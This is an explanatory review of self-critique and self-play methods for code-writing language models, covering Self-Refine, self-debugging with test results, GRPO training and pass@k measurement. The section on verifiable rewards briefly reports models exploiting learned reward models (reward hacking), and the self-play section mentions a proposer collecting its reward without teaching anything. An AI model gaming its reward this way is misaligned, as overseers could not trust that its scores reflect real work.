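# Self-critique and self-play in AI models that write code: how the loops work, what they improve and how they fail

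## The two loops and where their feedback comes from

Self-critique and self-play are two methods for making a large language model better at programming and reasoning without having people mark its answers. In a self-critique loop, a model produces an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, once or several times. In self-play, a model generates the tasks, or the opponent, that it then learns from. Self-critique changes only the answer, while self-play changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so affects every later answer. Researchers call both "self-improvement". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that this shared vocabulary hides large differences in ambition.

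Both loops need a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. Code is a popular subject for this work because running the program provides part of that signal. The signal's reliability varies widely, and most disputes about these methods are over how far to trust it.

### One function and one puzzle

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. The model might sort the list and return the second-to-last element. This correctly gives 5 for [3, 5, 8], but it gives 8 for [3, 8, 8], where the right answer is 3. If the developer then prompts the same model to look for faults, it may point out that repeated values break the function and rewrite it to drop duplicates before sorting. The new version handles [3, 8, 8] but crashes on [8, 8], where only one distinct number remains. Another round might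 catch the crash or break code that worked, since nothing in the loop so far has run the code.

This kind of self-critique, which uses no tests, tools, reference answer or other model, is called intrinsic self-correction. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, established the approach. Other versions of the loop give the model test results between drafts. Either way, only the corrected function remains when the session ends, and the model may write the same bug again if it gets the same request the next day.

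In self-play, the model also writes the problem. For example, a model acting as proposer writes a short Python function that accepts a string only if it has eleven characters, reads the same in both directions and contains exactly three a's. The same model, now acting as solver, makes eight attempts to find a string that the function accepts. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The Python interpreter, which runs the function on all eight strings, is the verifier, the general name for whatever decides whether an answer is right. Two strings pass, giving a solve rate of 0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the two successful rollouts more probable and text like the six failures less probable. Developers often train the proposer as well, rewarding it for tasks of suitable difficulty.

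### Counting successes

Unit tests are the usual verifier for ordinary programming requests. A unit test calls a function on a known input and compares the result with the expected output. For example, a function that finds the second-largest number should return 3 for [3, 8, 8]. Nearly every paper in this field uses such tests to report pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

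The usual way to estimate them comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass all the tests, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k attempts that contain no success. With 50 passes in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. It is tempting to use 1 − (1 − p)^k instead, with p the measured pass@1, but that shortcut gives a biased estimate.

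Chen and colleagues applied the measure to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. So the model could write correct programs for many problems on which a single attempt usually failed. Both loops try to exploit that gap. Training can raise pass@1 by making a model more consistent, without increasing the number of problems it can solve in a hundred attempts, so anyone claiming an improvement needs to say which of the two figures rose.

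### From a verdict to a training update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For chatbots, the score traditionally came from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version that replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function gives a fixed positive reward for answers it verifies as correct and zero for all others.

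In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used automatic checks to reward a model for correct answers. For mathematics, a rule compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For competition programming, the checker ran the code against predefined test cases. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The model had no human-written reasoning to imitate, but its pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training.

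The training rule behind that result is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Almost any attempt at an easy task would earn a reward of 1, so the rule compares each attempt's reward with the model's normal score on that task. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network to predict the normal score, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward. Each attempt i with reward r_i gets an "advantage"

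$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the work of Guo and colleagues. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Two brakes limit the change. A clipping rule caps the effect of any one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

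In the palindrome example, two successes in eight give an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would get only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65, so an attempt with the rarer outcome changes the model more. When the reward depends only on the final result, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a lucky answer reinforces the bad reasoning that led to it as well as the good. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the task, apart from the effect of the penalty term. A proposer in self-play therefore has to find tasks that the solver solves only some of the time.

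### Six sources of feedback

The training works the same way wherever the reward comes from. GRPO reinforces whatever scores above average, including mistakes that the verifier rewards. The table orders the common reward sources from weakest to strongest, based on how well a pass indicates that the code does what somebody wanted.

| Source of feedback | What a pass establishes | What people still supply |
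|---|---|---|
| The model's opinion | The model rates the answer as good | The request and the wording of the critique prompt |
| Agreement among its attempts | Most attempts reach the same answer | The questions and a rule for when two answers match |
| Tests the model wrote | The code meets the model's own expectations on inputs it chose | The problem statement and a safe place to run code |
| A program run | The code runs and gives this output | The task format, the interpreter and the time limits |
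| Human-written tests | The code gives the results people expected on the tested inputs | The problems and the tests for each of them |
| A formal proof | The code meets a specification on every input the specification covers | Usually the specification, and always the proof checker |

Chen, Wang and Qu use a coarser order, with formal verifiers at the top, then execution, then learned judges, and the model's confidence and self-agreement together at the bottom. In their corpus, feedback higher in this order goes with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, which seems right because papers at different levels also differ in models, tasks and budgets.

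The Codex experiments offer a cleaner comparison because they used two kinds of feedback to select from the same hundred attempts at each problem. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Selecting the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, a rough measure of its confidence, raised that to 44.5%. Selecting an attempt that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. The same tests were used for grading, so 77.5% is the highest score any selection method could reach with these attempts. Selecting by the model's own confidence achieved only 6.8 of the possible 39.8 percentage points of improvement.

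Agreement works better as feedback when wrong answers differ from one another and correct answers match. A majority vote among attempts raised the exam score of Guo and colleagues' model from 77.9% to 86.7%. Agreement is riskier as a training reward. When the majority is wrong, training makes the error more frequent (error reinforcement). *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes TTRL, a method that treats the majority answer as correct, and cites later work in which models trained on such votes came to produce less varied solutions. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a vote on code has to compare the programs' outputs.

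Tests that the model wrote still depend on its judgment, because a computer runs them but the model supplies the expected outputs. If the model missed the case of duplicates when writing the second-largest function, it may well miss it again when writing the tests.

What running a program without tests can show depends on the task. An interpreter is practically never wrong about what a program did, so running the code fully answers questions such as what a given program prints or whether a string satisfies the palindrome function. For the second-largest function, a run without tests shows only that the code didn't crash. Human-written tests add information about what the user wanted, but they take work to set up and can miss errors. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because solutions to many existing ones were already on GitHub, the source of the training data, and they built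 a sandbox to stop generated programs from damaging the host machine or reaching the network. Their problems have an average of 7.7 tests each, so a function can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

A formal proof removes that gap. Software such as the proof assistant Lean checks every step of an argument that the code meets its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) takes its reward from a verification toolchain. The weak point is then the specification, because if it omits the case of [8, 8], the software will certify a function that crashes on that input.

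"Without human feedback", then, normally means that no person marks answers while the loop runs. Guo and colleagues say their method still needed hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the human-written questions too, by having one model propose and solve its own coding tasks.

### From board games to programming puzzles

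Learning by self-play comes from games. Backgammon and Go programs had already learned this way when *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which began with random play and knew only the rules. It played against itself, and the rules determined whether each finished game scored −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusted its network to predict those scores and to imitate the moves its search preferred, and the updated network played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest programs, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. According to *SPIRAL* (2025), games provide automatic feedback and an opponent who improves at the same rate as the player.

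Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, asked whether self-play, as used for Go, could work for Python. Their first obstacle was that programming, unlike Go, has no clear winning condition. If the problems were described in English, people would have to check each description and its tests. They therefore used the format of *Programming Puzzles* (2021), in which each problem is a function and a solution is any input that makes it return True. Code suits self-play mainly because the interpreter can check answers even to newly invented problems.

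The researchers showed the model a sample of existing puzzles and had it write new ones. They filtered out about half, including duplicates and puzzles with trivial solutions. The model attempted each remaining puzzle 128 times, and an interpreter checked its solutions. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and fine-tuned the model on these puzzle-solution pairs. This trains the model to imitate its own successes and is simpler than GRPO. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, pass@100 on 228 held-out puzzles rose from 7.5% to 20.6%.

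Haluptzok and colleagues also measured how much checking solutions with the interpreter helped. Using a million puzzle-solution pairs from the stronger Codex, they trained GPT-Neo once on unchecked pairs and once on checked ones. Pass@100 reached 21.5% with unchecked pairs and 38.2% with checked pairs, so part of the gain came from copying a better model and a large part came from the check. Even checked pairs from a model with 125 million parameters raised the larger GPT-Neo to 15.4%. A second round of self-generated data added little, and they stopped there. Humans contributed only 155 training puzzles, five worked examples and the rules of the filter.

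*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) explains that a programming task also lacks the opposition that a game provides. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so long self-play should push both towards strong play. A proposer's reward instead peaks when the solver succeeds at a particular rate, around 0.2 in that paper's design, and the proposer can hold the rate there without teaching anything useful. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the proposer can collect its full reward by lengthening the numbers as the solver improves, while the solver practises little besides multiplication. The paper proposes basing the tasks on large amounts of real code and stopping self-play before the proposer perfects such a strategy. The loop then relies on human work again, since people wrote most of that code.

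## Asking a model to critique and revise its answer with no outside check

### How Self-Refine works

The simplest self-critique loop needs one model and three prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the version that most later work builds on or argues with. It runs as follows:

1. A generation prompt presents the task, and the model writes a first draft.
2. A feedback prompt presents the task and the draft, and the same model comments on the draft. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change.
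3. A refinement prompt presents the task with every draft and comment so far, and the model writes a new draft.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until a signal in the feedback ends the loop, such as a score that the model gives its own draft. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. In one of their examples, the first draft adds up the numbers from 1 to N one by one, the feedback is that this is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2, and the second draft uses the formula. The loop returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

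Self-Refine tested the loop on seven tasks, and the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score for chat replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, though GPT-4 also judged which reply was better. Two tasks involved code, but they tested its speed and readability, not its correctness. The share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Most of the improvement in speed came in the first round, when the average score across three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0. By the third round it had reached 28.8.

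On grade-school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% after it critiqued and revised its own answers. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five percentage points.

### Stopping with the correct answer known

Other methods from the same year did report large gains on reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of them, RCI and Reflexion, had used the benchmark's correct answers to decide when to stop. The model revised only wrong drafts, so it could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. It could also learn from each new round that its last answer was wrong, which rules out an option on a multiple-choice question.

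Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without using the correct answer to decide when to stop. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with that check, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. The drop was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the check and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it. Rewording the critique prompt changed the size of the drop, but no wording they tried produced a gain.

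Huang and colleagues also objected to the prompts in one of Self-Refine's tasks, which was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked about missing words. When Huang and colleagues moved that requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words without revision, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

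These scores come from 2023 models. Newer models often check their work while reasoning towards a first answer, so the gains and losses don't carry over to them directly. The reason for the disagreement still applies, because it is arithmetical.

### Counting fixed and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. Revision then spoils a share b of the right answers and fixes a share c of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

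$$a' = a - ab + (1-a)c$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model starts with accuracy a = 0.60, and revision spoils a fraction b = 0.05 of its right answers and fixes a fraction c = 0.10 of its wrong ones. It loses 3 percentage points and gains 4, ending at 0.61. If b is 0.10, it loses 6 points and ends at 0.58. At a = 0.90 there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision raises accuracy only if c is more than nine times b. If the loop uses the known correct answer to stop revising once the model is right, b is zero and accuracy can't fall.

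Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many wrong answers 29 open models fixed and how many right answers they spoiled when revising. Across three benchmarks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The results for two models that each fixed 35% of their wrong answers show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and gained 25.5 points even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and lost 1.1 points even though it spoiled only 5.4%. Some of the smaller model's gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning, because 17.4% is very low for grade-school maths and Zhang warns that the way a script extracts answers can change the outcome.

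### Which tasks gain

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, argue that whether self-correction helps depends on what a second look can do for a given task. Their best case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses one by one. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answer wrong, and it removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models.

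The same study found a similar pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. Two other models rated how easy each task's answers were to verify, and these ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (r = 0.65). Revision raised scores on logic-grid puzzles by 16.2 points but lowered them on film recommendations by 4.3. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time and did worse.

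Two things weaken the SAT result. The revision prompt included an instruction to check each clause one by one, which the first prompt lacked. This resembles the imbalance that Huang and colleagues criticised. The experiment also didn't compare revision with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation.

Self-critique can also lower accuracy on problems whose answers are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, reran Self-Refine on puzzles and competition maths. One puzzle was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and the result can be checked in seconds. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score on it from 17.3% to 33.7% but cut DeepSeek-R1's from 84.7% to 52.0%. Averaged over five tasks, one round of Self-Refine changed accuracy by −5 points for GPT-4o-mini, +2 for GPT-4o, −3 for o3-mini and −8 for DeepSeek-R1. All four models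 improved when, instead of critiquing their answers, they restated the problem as a general template of variables and constraints, then solved it again with the template in view.

The table applies the formula to some of these results. Revision helps when the fifth column is larger than the sixth.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | c/b | Ratio needed | Accuracy after |
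|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | over 100 | 3.7 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 7.2 | 5.3 | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 20.0% |
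| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 (Wan and colleagues) | 84.7% | 45% | 33% | 0.75 | 5.5 | 52.0% |

A gain can mean little. In the row for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 improved even though it lost most of the answers it had right, because it had few right to begin with. Four out of five of its revised answers were wrong.

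### Choosing which answers to revise

One remedy is to revise only the doubtful answers. Zhang trained small classifiers that used only the first response to decide whether to revise it, based on signals such as the model's confidence and whether its answer was in the expected format. Deciding before revision also avoids generating revisions that the system would throw away.

The results were mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising selectively gained only 0.6 points more than revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but under selective revision the classifier blocked the useful revisions and accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Even when Zhang picked the policy that looked best for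 each model and task, accuracy fell in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether tuning and testing always used separate examples.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short texts to the ages and sexes of their writers. In five of the six models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, stated confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness. DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence on average and was right 23% of the time. Three texts on one topic are weak evidence for a general claim, and Lee didn't test revision. Still, a stopping rule that relies on the model's stated confidence needs evidence that this confidence predicts correctness on the task at hand.

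### Reflecting or just answering again

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same tasks in two passes. On a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on their second pass, while none of the five models' scores changed by more than 1.4 points. On another task, predicting a film review's star rating, people's squared error fell by 18% and every model's error rose. They later tested GPT-5.2 on the maths questions, and its score fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

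They then had each model answer the questions ten more times without seeing its first answer, and compared these fresh answers with the revised ones. On the maths test, four of the five models did about equally well both ways, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse when revising. Tao and colleagues therefore describe revision as regeneration, meaning that the second answer is roughly what the model would have produced by starting over. They write that revision never significantly beat a fresh answer, but their results contain one exception, a rise from 53.0% to 54.8% for Claude 3.5 on questions about the order of events.

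The failure on film ratings came partly from the prompt, which told the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt that asked them to change an answer only if they found a specific error reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Zhang found a similar pattern on BoolQ, where all five revision prompts lowered average accuracy and the neutral one lowered it least.

Tao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that rereading its own answer can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the correct one, because it gives the model no new information. The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because more computation can also reduce uncertainty. A SAT formula, for example, already contains all the information needed to solve it, but the model still has to compute the solution. A second pass allows more computation, which is probably why it helps when the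 model uses the pass to carry out a check.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

To fix a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and replace it with a correct one. Experiments that test these skills separately differ on which ones models are weak at.

Models can detect many of their wrong answers, but they also flag many right ones. In Tao and colleagues' maths test, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. On film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on maths, science and common-sense questions. The models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and 25.1% of right ones. If a model that starts at 90% accuracy had those rates, about three quarters of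 the answers it flagged would be right.

Samanta and colleagues found that false alarms also get worse as the loop goes on, with the models recognising a smaller and smaller share of the right answers still in it. This is probably due in part to selection, since the right answers that a model recognises leave the loop early and the ones it has trouble recognising remain. Whatever the cause, extra rounds can lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

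In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that models that detect more of their errors don't necessarily correct more of them. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong maths solutions and fixed 27% of them, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and fixed 29%. However, Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that flagged every solution would have scored 100% on detection.

To study how well models locate errors, Samanta and colleagues had them write their reasoning in separate steps. When an answer was wrong, the model identified the first faulty step, discarded it and everything after it, and continued from there. Separate steps made errors easier to locate. Depending on the model, 36–90% of attempts kept only sound reasoning, compared with 17–67% for ordinary running text. The reference location of the first error came from a consensus of three Claude models, so these figures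 are more reliable as a comparison than as absolute rates.

A model can correct fewer errors with a wrong guess about where an error is than with no guess. When Li gave models their own guess as a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30.

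The main weakness of less capable models is correcting errors. Tao and colleagues told models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. Picking at random from the three remaining options would fix 33% of them. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 fixed 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only 17%, which is worse than guessing. Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in 2023 when they read 35 failed revisions. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misplaced the error in 33%. In the other 6%, the model applied a good suggestion incorrectly.

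Small models have trouble correcting their reasoning even when they are shown the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their failed reasoning and the right answer, and had them write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The models then used the hint to try the question again. Average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, even though only wrong answers were retried, so no right answer could be lost. The models might have got some of those questions right on a retry without the hint. Longer hints went with smaller gains, often because the model had started to repeat itself or invent a continuation of the problem.

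Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, meaning that they misread the problem rather than miscalculate, and that rereading seldom fixes these. The evidence is weak because the strongest of Li's three models made only 30 errors, and the models themselves classified them. If Li is right, c falls as a rises, while the ratio required by the formula increases.

### Errors that stay in the conversation

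Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and comment in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The same text can also lead the model to repeat them. A model predicts what comes next from the text so far, and after a wrong step the most likely continuation often assumes that the step was correct. This error reinforcement happens within a single conversation, without any training. In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, a retry succeeded 2.7 times as often when the text it continued from was free of errors.

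Confidence in a wrong answer can grow in the same way. Zhang measured the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer on BoolQ before and after revision, and found that it fell for a substantial share of questions. BoolQ questions have yes-or-no answers, so a fall normally means that the wrong answer became more probable. This result covers one model on one benchmark after one round of revision, and the evidence that confidence builds up over many rounds is even weaker.

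Models are also less critical of their own text. Tao and colleagues found that both people and models changed their own answers less often than others' answers, and that the difference was much larger for models. The published prompts presented each earlier answer as another annotator's, so the models probably weren't favoring answers they knew to be their own. A model probably finds its own answer convincing because it would give much the same answer again. The same bias causes problems when models judge finished work. In a critique loop, a critic with the same blind spots as the writer will approve the errors that most need attention.

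Starting the critique in a fresh conversation hides the old reasoning from the model, which still overlooks the same kinds of errors. Samanta and colleagues had the model write questions about the facts and calculations in its answer, then respond to them without seeing that answer. The share of errors it caught rose from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms.

### When to use the loop

The loop suits tasks that have many acceptable answers and requirements that can be checked by reading the text, such as making code more readable or checking that a draft covers everything the user listed. The first prompt should also state those requirements, which may remove some of the apparent need for revision. Most of the improvement comes from the first round. The revision prompt should make it easy for the model to leave its answer unchanged, and the system should save the original.

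For questions with a right answer, a developer can estimate b and c from a labelled sample of the real task. The sample has to be fairly large, because at 90% accuracy 200 questions yield only 20 wrong answers. If revision fixes five of those, spoiling five of the 180 right answers cancels the gain. Averages from other people's experiments are a poor substitute but give a sense of scale. The models tested by Samanta and colleagues fixed an average of 10.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of right ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy once initial accuracy passes about 73%.

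That makes the loop a poor default for strong models on tasks they mostly get right, and for small models that can't use their own feedback. Methods such as SCoRe try to train models to correct their own answers instead of prompting them to do it. There is little direct evidence on prompting alone for programming, and none of the 2026 experiments above tested whether rereading makes code more correct. Rereading worked best on tasks such as SAT, where a short program could check the answer instead, without false alarms. When the code can run, a developer should run it before asking the model to critique it.

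## Revising code with test results

Running the code improves the critique loop in two ways. The loop can stop once the tests pass, without revising a program that already passes, and a failed test gives the model information it couldn't reliably get by rereading its draft. But stopping when the tests pass also makes the loop easy to overrate, because any method that retries until the tests pass will beat a single attempt.

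### From a failed test to a new draft

In the earlier example, the second draft of the function that finds the second-largest number crashes on [8, 8] with a Python IndexError. The system puts the request, the draft and a report of the failure into a new prompt. The model explains what went wrong, for example that a list with one distinct number has no second-largest number, and rewrites the function to handle that case. The system reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats until they all pass or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

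Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, got this loop to work by prompting alone. They allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer. They also varied what the model received after a failure. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on TransCoder, which asks for Python translations of 560 C++ functions, and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems described in English.

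| What GPT-4 received | TransCoder | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one attempt) | 77.3% | 72.8% |
| A statement that the program was wrong | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| The test results | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| The test results and its own explanation of the code | 90.4% | 80.4% |

When the loop ran no tests, GPT-4 reached at most 78.4% on TransCoder and 76.4% on MBPP. The MBPP figures better indicate whether repaired code was correct, because the model was given only one of the three grading tests on MBPP but all ten on TransCoder.

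*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write up to six tests for each problem. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection on the cause, which went into the prompt for the next attempt. GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. The model's tests were weaker on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

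Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. It stayed at 60% with tests but no reflections, and fell to 52% with reflections but no tests. This suggests that the model needs both test results and an explanation of the failure to improve, although each eight-point difference amounts to only four problems.

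### Repair against a fresh attempt

These gains are measured against a single attempt. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) objected that the computation used for repair could instead generate fresh attempts. When tests are available, the system can keep any attempt that passes, so repair is useful only if it solves more problems than fresh attempts would with the same amount of computation.

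If a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time, two independent attempts solve 1 − 0.7² = 51% of problems. One attempt followed by one repair solves a fraction 0.3 + 0.7r, where r is the share of failures that repair fixes. Repair therefore solves more problems than a second fresh attempt only if r is above 30%.

Real attempts are not independent in this way, because a problem that defeats one attempt is likely to defeat the next. Codex's results show this, since an equal chance on every problem would have let a hundred attempts solve practically all of them, not 70.2%. Suppose instead that a set of 100 problems contains 20 easy ones, which the model solves 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which it solves 15% of the time. The average is still 30%. The first attempt leaves 2 easy and 68 hard problems, and a second fresh attempt solves about 12 of those 70. Two attempts therefore solve 42% of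 the set, and repair wins if it fixes more than 17% of failures. In general, repair wins if

$$r > \bar{p} - \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{1-\bar{p}}$$

where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, and p̄ and Var(p) are its average and variance across problems. The more the problems differ in difficulty, the less repair has to achieve. The remaining failures are also harder to repair, however, so a developer has to measure r on those failures. The comparison should count tokens too, since a repair prompt carries the old program and the error report.

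Olausson and colleagues compared repairing code with generating fresh attempts on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection that includes competition problems. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh attempts, but two drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh attempts. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close to correct, while repeatedly repairing a bad draft mostly wastes attempts.

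The advantage of repair didn't rise steadily with model strength. On APPS, GPT-4 gained up to 8% from repair, while the weaker GPT-3.5 gained little. On HumanEval, the still weaker Code Llama gained up to 10%, while GPT-3.5, which already solved most of the problems, gained up to 3%. Stronger models repair more programs, but their fresh attempts also succeed more often.

Better feedback helped more consistently. Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval succeeded 9.1% of the time with its own feedback, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the participants' were plainly inaccurate. The participants could see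 two of GPT-4's explanations as they wrote, so some of their success may have come from correcting or building on GPT-4's work. Even so, GPT-4 could use their explanations to fix many programs that it couldn't diagnose itself.

### Newer models and coding agents

Fresh attempts still match or beat repair for small models, but for larger ones, repair now seems to match fresh attempts or beat them by a few points. The table combines results from *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026). MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with many more tests.

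| Model and benchmark | Attempts allowed | Solved with fresh attempts | Solved with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ (Verma) | 9 | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, MBPP+ (Verma) | 9 | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MBPP+ (Verma) | 9 | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval (Arimbur) | 5 | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval (Arimbur) | 5 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
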